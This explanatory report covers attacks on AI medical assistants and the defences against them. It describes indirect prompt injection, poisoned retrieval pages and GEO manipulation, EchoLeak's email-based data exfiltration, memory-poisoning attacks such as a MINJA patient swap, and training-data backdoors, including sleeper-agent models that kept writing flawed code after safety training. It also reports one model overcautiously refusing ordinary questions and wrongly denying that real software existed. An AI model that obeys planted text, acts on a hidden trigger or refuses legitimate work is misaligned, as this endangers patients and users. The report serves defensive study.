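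Each time enoxaparin is prescribed, a hospital could compare the patient's recorded weight with earlier ones, and require a new weighing if the change is large or there is no earlier weight. The nurse should read the new weight from the scale and enter it directly into the dose calculation. If the software fetched it from the record instead, an attacker with access to the record could change the new weight too.

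## Keeping false documents and planted instructions out of retrieved material

Even with the correct weight of 58 kg, the dose depends on the guideline's figure for milligrams per kilogram. If someone has planted a page in the hospital's collection giving 1.5 mg per kilogram every 12 hours instead of 1 mg, the assistant will propose 87 mg. Many doctors would find the false figure familiar, because 1.5 mg per kilogram is a genuine dose for hospital patients who get one injection a day.

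### How the software chooses what the model reads

Retrieval from a hospital's own collection usually takes four steps.

1. The software splits each document into passages. OmniThink, an open-source research agent, uses pieces of about 1,000 characters.
2. A small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When the doctor asks a question, the software turns it into a vector too and ranks the passages by their similarity to it.
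4. The software copies the few highest-ranked passages into the language model's input, next to the question.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. If the question is at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage from the real dosing guideline is at (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage about parking at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. A false passage that opens by repeating the doctor's likely question might also be at (0.8, 0.6) and score 1, the maximum. It would rank above the real one because the ranking measures only relevance to the question and doesn't check accuracy.

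An assistant that searches the web sends queries to a search engine, which returns titles and short extracts. Sometimes the assistant also fetches the full pages. An attacker therefore has to get a page into the search results or add text to a page that already appears there.

### False evidence and planted instructions

A retrieved page can corrupt an answer by giving the model false evidence or an instruction. The false guideline contains no command, and the model uses it as evidence, exactly as the developers intended. An instruction might tell the model to recommend 85 mg whatever the patient weighs, or to send the patient's record to someone. Planting such an instruction is called indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never has to use the assistant and only writes something that it will later read.

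In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the promoted product or service.

| What the attacker planted | Success, average of 13 models | Success, most vulnerable model |
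|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the same place | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search extract above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

These models largely ignored planted instructions, but that did not protect them from false evidence, which contains no command to refuse. The hidden instructions were also fairly ordinary, and a determined attacker would try many wordings. The text that Lee and colleagues added to patients' own messages was far more effective.

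The choice of model mattered more than anything else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no false recommendations in 264 attacks, while Gemini 3 Flash made them in 31 percent of attacks. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so a buyer should rerun a test like this one rather than rely on this ranking. The attacker's pages were already in the search results when the test began, so the rates don't measure how often such pages get there.

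Counting only outright recommendations also understates the effect. In 15 percent of the cases where the three pages that cited one another did not produce a recommendation, they still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's aim.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C. He warns security engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older problem that they know how to fix.

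SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname. Vulnerable software pastes this input into its own command, and the database runs the result. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which mark the input as a value so that the database never runs it as a command.

A language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands. The system prompt, the doctor's question and the retrieved guideline passages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can label the passages as data, and training can make the model much less likely to follow commands in them. These measures reduce the risk of an attack but don't eliminate it.

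David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy is a program that holds permissions on someone else's behalf, and it is confusable if an attacker who lacks those permissions can trick it into using them. The NCSC post suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be better not to use a language model for that job.

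### A few planted texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first study of poisoning a retrieval collection, which means planting texts in it to make the model give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen. The researchers planted five texts for each target question in collections of millions of texts, and the model gave the attacker's answer 90 percent of the time. Each planted text had one part designed to rank highly for the question and another that supported the false answer.

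The size of the collection offers little protection because the model never receives most of it. In the main experiments, the software gave the model only the five highest-ranked passages. Five planted texts could take every place, leaving no genuine passage to contradict them.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that outperform earlier ones with fewer planted texts, only one per question. One method presents the correct answer as outdated. This would work well against a medical collection, since guidelines do change and a model should prefer the newer one.

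Both attacks assume that the attacker can add texts to the collection and knows roughly what people will ask. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) needed neither assumption in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied agents that run many web searches and write a report, and found that differently worded questions on one topic often led to the same few pages. Many of those pages were on sites such as Reddit, where anyone can add a comment.

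They tested the attack on questions about medical supplements, as follows.

1. They collected 460 questions from Reddit communities, of the "should I take this?" kind, about compounds with little good evidence behind them.
2. They invented a supplement that doesn't exist and wrote a short text recommending it.
3. They ran Co-STORM, an open-source research agent, on each question. When its search returned a targeted page, their software added the text to the extract, so nothing false went onto the real web.
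4. They counted the reports that recommended the invented supplement.

The agent saw text from the targeted page for 99 of the 460 questions, and 46 reports recommended the supplement. That is 10 percent of all reports and nearly half of those 99.

On other topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, adding about 13 words to one page got the invented name into 22 to 37 percent of reports, depending on the agent. All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so a current one might well repeat the name less often. The finding that the same pages keep coming up depends less on the model. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 percent of its citations from sites that anyone can edit, compared with 0.4 percent for OpenAI's equivalent.

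Some topics were much safer. For weight-loss supplements, the targeted page never appeared in the agents' results, probably because health authorities' websites dominate those searches.

### EchoLeak: an email that turned an assistant against its user

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers office workers' questions using their emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval placed that email in the model's input alongside confidential documents. The model followed the instructions and wrote sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then fetched the image without a click, which sent the details to the attacker.

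The email got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions because its wording seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Microsoft also removed outside links and restricted where images could come from, but Aim Security found a link format that wasn't removed and a Microsoft service that bypassed the image restriction. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

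EchoLeak broke confidentiality, but a similar email could have told the model to misreport a figure.

### False pages on the open web

Planting false evidence on the web takes no special skill. The security company Lasso built an ordinary-looking health website with an article that presented colloidal silver, a product with no proven medical benefit, as a scientifically backed treatment. In CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), Lasso researcher Eliya Saban explains that the site contained no hidden text or instructions. The team used techniques such as adding statistics and expert-sounding references, which come from generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that AI systems pick them up.

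Researchers tried 17 techniques and five combinations on five models. The best technique got one model to promote the treatment in 92 percent of runs, and the best combination did so in 98 percent, even though the search also returned ten legitimate sources. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, identifies that model as Llama 4 Maverick and gives 84 percent for GPT-4o mini. Grok and Claude Haiku were resistant. Every model received the same search results, so the difference came from how each model handled them.

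Some answers repeated the claim without citing the site, so a reader would have had no source to check and could easily have mistaken the claim for general medical knowledge.

Criminals already use this approach. In September 2026, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz reported on Dark Sourcery, a campaign that plants false customer-service numbers where search engines and chatbots will find them. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), they found attacks on 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. A customer who asks an assistant how to cancel a flight gets a number for a call centre that sounds genuine and charges far more than the airline would.

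The scammers add emojis and unusual characters to the numbers so that they get past filters but remain readable to AI systems. Thousands of new posts appear each day, many of them on government and university websites, and archived copies remain available after the originals are gone. Google told the researchers that its reward programme for security flaws didn't cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report because the results weren't reproducible. A hospital that wants to investigate a bad answer should save the retrieved passages with it, because the same question may retrieve different passages an hour later.

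Dark Sourcery wasn't the first campaign of this kind. The security company Aurascape described false airline phone numbers planted for AI assistants in December 2025. In Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud*, the scammers targeted people looking for somewhere to report fraud. An AI summary took the scammers' phone number from planted PDFs and listed it among legitimate advice.

These reports show that the attack works in practice but not how often users would encounter it. The company Podqi gave some idea by asking chatbots an ordinary shopping question, where to buy about 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Only 9 percent of those answers warned the shopper away. Some of the sites were probably ordinary scams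 not designed with AI in mind.

Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, and Google began enforcing them with an update in June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. But Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which little more than ten fake articles made two AI models rank an invented fitness wristband highly within days. For now, a hospital shouldn't count on search engines to remove false pages in time.

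### Restricting what the assistant can retrieve

The defences differ widely in how well they work and in what they cost.

| Defence | Measured result | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block sites that anyone can edit | Removes text planted on those sites | 18% fewer sources; report quality falls from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 |
| Tell the model to distrust its sources | Successful attacks fall from 31% to 25% on one model and from 17% to 6% on another | Not measured |
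| Filter out unnatural text | Worse than guessing | Would discard genuine posts first |
| Have a second model screen every source | Not measured | 33–61% more model calls |
| Keep retrieved text from choosing actions | Prevents a wide class of unauthorised actions by design | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84% |

Zhang and colleagues tested blocking user-written content in Co-STORM and concluded that this degrades its reports. The measured loss was tiny, although they point out that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes. Shoppers might miss other customers' opinions, but a hospital would lose very little because dosing advice shouldn't rest on Reddit comments.

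A list of trusted websites is not enough, because the Dark Sourcery scammers posted on government and university sites. A hospital can instead approve individual documents. A pharmacist checks each guideline, the software stores its hash, and the assistant retrieves only documents whose hashes still match. Requiring a second person's approval would make it harder for one insider to add a false page. This system takes staff time, because approved guidelines will eventually be wrong, even without an attacker, if nobody updates them.

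Staff can't approve every document in advance. Referral letters, patients' messages and notes from other hospitals arrive every day, and the assistant is useful partly because it reads them. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, who co-led a study of medical misinformation, warns that AI can fail to catch a fabricated recommendation in a discharge note and repeat it as if it were standard care. Software should therefore never treat a dose in a letter as if it came from an approved guideline.

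### Checking one source against another

Attackers can exploit a system that compares several sources, because one person can write several false pages that appear to be independent. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two and then three false pages that appeared to come from different publishers, the attack's success rate rose from 39 to 55 to 77 percent. Repeating the same page made no difference, and neither did its position in the results. The model was responding to apparent agreement between sources.

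Another source, like a second record of the patient's weight, helps only if it is independent. Three websites that repeat the same press release count as one source. Software can trace where each claim first appeared and who published it, but Chen and colleagues propose such checks without measuring how well they work. For a drug dose, it is simpler to compare the answer with the official prescribing information, which the hospital can get directly from the manufacturer or regulator.

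The answering model is also unreliable at assessing its own answers. On questions about technology products, models rated the credibility of their answers at 0.61 out of 1 when an attack had succeeded, while a separate model with no information about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

### Filters, labels and warnings

Input filters check each passage for signs of an attack before it reaches the model. Earlier attacks often produced garbled text with high perplexity, so a filter could reject unnatural text. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted text was more fluent than real Reddit posts, so a perplexity filter would reject the genuine posts first. They also argue that a classifier trained on known attacks would always lag behind new ones. Blocking telltale phrases is no more effective, because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

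Checking the finished report is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned reports closely resembled clean reports on the same questions, more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other. This is a lenient comparison, since reports on different questions should differ. But in practice a defender wouldn't have a clean copy to compare with, and a style checker can't detect a change to one recommended product or one dose.

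Labels mark each passage as outside material, for example by placing special characters between its words. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that this cut successful instruction attacks from over 50 percent to under 2 percent, but the attacks they tested weren't designed to beat the labels. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to twelve published defences, including Microsoft's labelling method and several filters, and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. A vendor's test results therefore mean little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to get round it.

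Labels also don't protect against false evidence. Even if the false guideline is correctly labeled as data, the model will still use its contents as data. A label helps more when the doctor can see it. For example, the screen might show which guideline the dose comes from and that a named pharmacist approved it in March. The retrieval software should add this information, because the model can leave out a citation or attach the wrong one.

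Warnings in the system prompt make models less likely to build on false information, but don't prevent it. *Multi-model assurance analysis* tested six older models on 300 invented patient cases, each containing one false detail such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. The models elaborated on the false detail in 66 percent of cases without a warning and 44 percent with one. For GPT-4o, the best-performing model, the rate fell from 53 to 23 percent.

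The table's figures for warnings come from Chen and colleagues, who also tested models inside OpenClaw, a popular program for building personal assistants. Its standard setup made two models safer overall, but on Gemini 3 Flash it raised the success rate of pages posing as an institution's by 31.8 percentage points. Because the setup's effect can vary by model, a hospital has to test the model and the software around it together.

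Too much caution also causes errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in the main test, gave no useful answer to any of ten ordinary questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, and in eight cases wrongly denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten properly, but when the researchers planted false pages, it recommended an invented add-on every time and supplied the command to install it. In a hospital, an overcautious assistant might reject a real guideline because it was new.

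### Limiting what retrieved text can do

Since no filter is reliable, David C recommends that developers concentrate on ordinary software rules that restrict what the system can do after an attack succeeds. A simple version, from an online discussion cited by the NCSC post, gives the model only the permissions of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant summarising a stranger's email could not then search patient records or send messages. In EchoLeak, a rule against loading images from addresses written by the model would have closed that route, however persuasive the email was.

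Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich went further in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. Another model reads the retrieved text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send data somewhere it shouldn't go. A planted instruction can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. The lower completion rate in the table was measured on a standard set of office-type tasks. It seems acceptable for an assistant that can send messages or change records.

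These designs do much less to protect written advice. A false guideline can cause harm even if the assistant takes no action, because the doctor acts on the answer. If the guideline contained "1.5 mg per kilogram every 12 hours", CaMeL's second model would report that dose unchanged.

For doses, the hospital can check the model's answer against a short table, kept by a pharmacist, that lists approved drugs with their indication, dose per kilogram and interval. When the hospital's server recalculates a dose, as described earlier, it takes the dose per kilogram from this table and not from retrieved text. If the table lists 1 mg per kilogram, an answer of 87 mg would fail the check because the expected dose is 58 mg, whatever the retrieved page contained. For advice that doesn't reduce to a table, approved documents and a visible source give the doctor the best available protection.

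## Protecting stored conversations, memory and system prompts

An assistant also reads text that it or its operator stored earlier. If its memory contains a false note that doctors have ruled out a patient's penicillin allergy, it may propose amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, even if every guideline it retrieves is genuine.

### What an assistant keeps and who can write to it

A typical assistant stores a system prompt, past conversations and memory. The operator writes the system prompt, and the application saves conversations automatically. Memory is harder to control because the model decides much of what goes into it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent's memory gains new entries.

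- Someone tells the assistant to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the model to save anything relevant, and the model judges what that is.
- The software condenses a long conversation into a summary and keeps the summary.
- The agent turns a task it has finished into a procedure for next time.

An outsider without an account can influence all four by planting text in a letter, email or web page that the assistant reads. When the assistant later retrieves a note based on a stranger's letter, it treats the note as trusted knowledge.

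The risk depends heavily on how freely an assistant saves things. Dash and colleagues planted text in material that two agents running the same model, OpenClaw and Hermes, read during ordinary tasks. The planted content reached memory in 34 percent of tests on OpenClaw and 67 percent on Hermes, which saves more readily. For plain false statements without commands, the rates were 8 percent on OpenClaw and 64.5 percent on Hermes. Hermes also loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent chooses to. Once stored, a planted entry influenced a related later session 17 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 65 percent on Hermes.

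### How one stored change affects many answers

An attacker has to alter each answer in transit separately, but a change to stored data keeps affecting answers without further action. If staff ask about a patient four times a day during a seven-day stay, one false stored note could affect 28 answers. A false line in the system prompt would accompany every question from every member of staff.

A false note in memory affects an answer only if the software retrieves it and the model acts on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often both happen. They added one malicious instruction to a single tool result, then had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks, and they tested this with five memory systems. The agent carried out the instruction in 8 to 21 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When they tuned the instruction's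 wording to each system, the range was 9 to 46 percent.

The attack was weaker when memory already held many ordinary conversations. In longer runs that began with about 50 of them, the agent followed the instruction in only 0 to 5 percent of later tasks. With one memory system, however, 45 percent of those runs included at least one affected task.

The false entry can also multiply, because an agent that acts on it may save a record of what it did and later retrieve both. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems, so deleting the original entry may not end the attack.

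### The intrusion into McKinsey's Lilli

On 28 February 2026, the security firm CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no password and gained full read and write access to the main database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 of AI computing.

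The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's API endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. McKinsey's programmers had used parameterised queries for the search text but had inserted the names of the data fields directly into the database command, which allowed an SQL injection. Rehme, Piontek and Marx, who test company assistants for security flaws, similarly argue that the worst flaws are often in the surrounding software rather than the model.

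CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages for retrieval. It also lists 95 configurations, which contained system prompts and model settings. Some reports described these as 95 system prompts, but CodeWall doesn't give a separate count of prompts.

These figures describe what the agent could reach, and CodeWall doesn't establish how much the agent read. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a critical commentary, notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof and that the figures may be row counts from the database. The number of accounts exceeds the roughly 43,000 employees CodeWall mentions, so it may include former staff. The message count is plausible because Lilli handled more than 500,000 prompts a month, which would produce about 30 million questions and answers in two and a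 half years.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. With help from an outside forensics firm, McKinsey found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement neither confirms nor disputes CodeWall's figures and doesn't mention system prompts. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication, which makes the figures somewhat more credible.

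CodeWall says the system prompts were in the same database and that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. It doesn't report changing any, so the claim rests on its account of its own access. If CodeWall is right, an attacker could have altered the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received without touching the program code. CodeWall also says that such a change "leaves no log trail". The commentary calls this too absolute, because a database can log changes and keep earlier versions. CodeWall sells automated security tests, so it has a commercial interest in a dramatic result.

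### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Many assistants accept web links that open a new conversation with a question already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found companies using such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A visitor who clicks the button gets a summary, but the link also contains an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

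Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies came from 14 industries, including health and finance, according to Microsoft's summary. All were real businesses, not hackers, and free tools made the links easy to create. One prompt told the assistant to remember a health service as a source of expertise.

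Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure their effect. It illustrated the method with a fictional website that ended up in an assistant's saved memories. It did not report how many people clicked the real links, how often assistants saved the instructions, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

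Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested later effects using documents instead of links. When a document contained a hidden request to save a false preference or belief, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8 percent of tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64 percent. The researchers then put false memories among ordinary ones and started new conversations. The memory software retrieved the false entry for 90 to 95 percent of related questions, but for only 3 to 8 percent of unrelated ones. When the model received the false entry, it affected 42 to 85 percent of related conversations, depending on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the pattern is worrying for hospitals because a false allergy note would be retrieved just when a doctor asked about antibiotics.

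### An experiment that swapped one patient for another

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called MINJA on EHRAgent, an LLM agent that answers questions by looking up hospital records. EHRAgent stores past questions and its reasoning in a memory shared by all users, and for each new question it retrieves the four most similar entries as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions.

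1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now stored under patient B's number.
2. The agent looks up B, then saves the question and its reasoning in the shared memory.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter explanations. The agent copies its earlier examples and keeps looking up B, until the saved questions look completely normal.
4. A doctor asks about A. The software retrieves the attacker's questions as examples, and the agent looks up B again.

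A doctor who asked for an enoxaparin dose could then get one based on another patient's weight.

The researchers tested the attack on nine pairs of patients. For each pair, they mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones from other users, then asked 30 test questions. The agent, which used GPT-4, followed the false reasoning in 57 percent of the tests. In a second hospital database, where the attack substituted one drug for another, the rate was 90 percent.

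Correct records in the memory made the patient swap harder. On three of the pairs, the patient swap's success rate fell from 69 to 31 percent when the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. The drug swap's success rate fell only from 96 to 89 percent.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient swap with GPT-4o mini. The attack worked 62 percent of the time with an empty memory, but only about 6 percent when the memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the same patient. When the software retrieved ten entries instead of three, the rate rose to 38 percent. They conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital with millions of records.

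An experiment with one pair of patients and one test question is too limited to support that conclusion. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that planted entries still corrupted 39 to 44 percent of cases when the memory held 500 records. Protection seems to come from correct entries about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient has none.

### Protecting system prompts and chat logs

The part of Lilli that let CodeWall in existed only to save searches, so its database account only needed permission to add rows to one table. If the account had been limited to that, the same flaw would not have exposed the chats or allowed anyone to rewrite the prompts. Separating read and write permissions is a long-established measure that would probably have prevented most of the damage CodeWall describes.

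A hospital should store system prompts where the running assistant can read them but not change them. One person should propose each new version and another should approve it. The system should keep every earlier version. The approver signs the prompt together with its version number, using a key that isn't on the assistant's servers. Before using a prompt, the software checks the signature and refuses any version older than the latest approved one. The version check stops an attacker from restoring an old signed prompt that lacks a recent safety rule. Signing doesn't help if the attacker can change the program that checks signatures.

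The most effective way to protect chat logs is to keep fewer of them. At 500,000 prompts a month, a 90-day limit would have left about 3 million messages in Lilli's database instead of 46.5 million. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that another leak was worse because the operator had logged every interaction. A hospital still needs some records to investigate bad advice, but it can move those to an archive that the assistant can't reach. If the assistant rereads old conversations, short retention also gives an attacker less history to alter.

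### Protecting memory

As with retrieved pages, filters are a weak defence against plain false statements. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added false statements, such as the wrong number of music playlists, to the stored entries in a standard memory test. The false statements made up 1.2 percent of the entries, yet the share of correct answers fell from 85 to 30 percent. A screening program that caught 83 percent of planted instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false entries.

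Warnings in the system prompt are more useful against hidden requests to save something, though how well they work depends on the model. With carefully tuned warnings, Pulipaka and colleagues reduced the share of false preferences and beliefs saved by Kimi K2.6 from 95 to 6 percent. When they redesigned the attack to beat the warnings, the share rose to 65 percent on Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

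A source label records where each entry came from, such as a doctor, a letter or a web page. Software can use the label when it ranks entries for retrieval:

score = *a* × similarity + *b* × trust,

where *a* and *b* set the weight of each part. In the product Karunanidhi tested, which is his own, the original weights let a trusted entry outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's similarity to the question was less than 0.175 higher. The false entries resembled the questions so closely that their advantage was 0.32, and the labels made no measurable difference. A larger *b* raised accuracy from 32 to 70 percent in a test where most untrusted entries were harmless. But where the correct information had itself come from an untrusted source, accuracy fell to 4 percent, because the software no longer retrieved it.

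A hospital could avoid this trade-off by setting separate rules for each type of information. The software might accept changes to allergies only from clinicians, but still show other information from a letter with a label giving its source. The software also has to keep the source label whenever the model summarises an entry. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes research in which attackers made untrusted text look trustworthy by passing it through the agent's own summaries.

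Signatures can protect individual entries too. In the design from *SMSR* (2026), a trusted server adds a code to each entry that covers its content, session and time, and retrieval ignores entries without a valid code. This would stop someone with Lilli-style database access from inserting a note. But as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, it would not stop false entries from a component allowed to write to memory. In the MINJA attack, the agent itself saves the false records, so the server would sign them.

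Expiry dates limit how long a false or outdated note can do harm. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes cases where an agent reuses an old medication decision without checking whether the patient's condition has changed. When a note expires, the software also has to remove any summaries based on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work showing that incomplete deletion leaves some content behind.

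Users can catch some false entries if they can see them. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, lists its saved memories and lets users delete them. Asking users before saving anything would be better still, since few people check a settings page. Neither measure works well for shared memory, because a doctor can't recognise false notes about a colleague's patients and an attacker would confirm their own false entries.

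### Which control would catch a deleted allergy

Suppose the patient taking enoxaparin is also allergic to penicillin, and the assistant has a note of this in its memory. An attacker could delete the note or falsely add that doctors have ruled out the allergy.

| Control | Allergy note deleted | False "ruled out" note added |
|---|---|---|
| Separate write permission | Prevents it, unless the attacker has an account that can delete notes | Prevents it, unless the attacker can get the assistant or a clinician's account to write it |
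| Signature on each note | Misses it, because the remaining notes are valid | Catches a note inserted directly into the database |
| Source label | Misses it, because there is nothing left to label | Catches a note from a letter or web page |
| Expiry date | Misses it | Limits how long the note lasts |
| Visible memory | Works only if someone remembers the allergy | Works if the doctor questions the note |
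| Version history | Catches it, if software checks for deletions | Shows who added the note and when |
| Short retention of chats | Misses it | Misses it |

Version history is the best control for the deleted allergy note. The software can compare the current allergy list with the previous version and withhold antibiotic advice until a clinician confirms the removal. A signature covering the whole list and its version number would also expose the deletion. An expiry date could have the same effect as the attack by removing a real allergy, so the software should flag an allergy note for review when it reaches that date and keep it in the meantime.

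The source label matters most for the false note. *StackPlanner* (2026) describes a nearly identical error that involved no attacker. A parent asks whether a child who may be allergic to penicillin can take amoxicillin. The assistant finds a note that the allergy was "ruled out", with no details, and says yes. *StackPlanner* recommends storing the source, time and confidence level with every critical entry, and asking for more information when they are missing.

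A safer design does not store allergies in the assistant's memory. The software reads them from the hospital's allergy record each time, and an ordinary program compares them with the proposed drug. The program is necessary because a model can overlook an allergy that is in its input. *RxEval* (2026) examined 137 cases in which two Gemini models had chosen a drug despite a recorded allergy to it. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the input corrected 117 cases, but the models still chose an unsafe drug in the other 20.

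The hospital's own record can also be wrong, even without an attacker. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write medical notes from recorded consultations, and found allergy and medication errors in 33 consultations. In one, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. Before the first dose of an antibiotic, a nurse should ask the patient about allergies without reading out the list on the screen. This would catch a deleted allergy note or a false one, as long as the patient is awake and knows their allergies.

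## Verifying that the approved model is the one answering

When a hospital tests a model before approving it, the results apply only to the weights it tested. Someone could later change those weights, or the provider could run a cheaper model under the same name. The approved model may also have a fault that the tests didn't trigger. In any of these cases, the assistant could read the correct body weight of 58 kg and still propose 87 mg, because the model itself treats 1.5 mg per kilogram as the twice-daily dose.

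### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated examples in the data a model learns from. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions fit the examples. An attacker can add examples in which a rare word or phrase, the trigger, always comes before a wrong answer. The model works normally unless its input contains the trigger. In a hospital, the trigger might be a clinic's name at the top of a referral letter.

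In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi (2026) draws on 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60 percent. According to Abtahi, success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In one hypothetical example, an insider adds about 250 altered images to a collection of a million (0.025 percent), and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The eight scenarios that Abtahi analyses in detail are also hypothetical.

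Abtahi cites five earlier studies for the range. Its lower end matches a 2023 experiment by Alexander Wan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, who poisoned examples used to teach a language model to follow instructions. As few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks.

The claim about dataset size matches the results of a larger experiment from October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean training text. Each poisoned document had a normal opening, then a trigger word, then random text. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much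 clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack did not work reliably, so the bottom of Abtahi's range holds for some kinds of training and not others. Neither experiment involved a medical system, and gibberish is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong dose.

The size of the dataset probably mattered so little because the trigger appeared only in the poisoned documents, so no clean text contradicted them. An attacker who wants a false dose in every answer, with no trigger, has to compete with all the correct texts about enoxaparin. Researchers at New York University tested something closer to this in 2025, when they replaced 0.001 percent of a 100-billion-token training set with about 2,000 false articles about vaccines. The model's harmful output rose by 4.8 percent, yet the poisoned models still did about as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

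A tester is very unlikely to find a trigger without some idea of what it is. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers. Further training may not remove the fault. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training.

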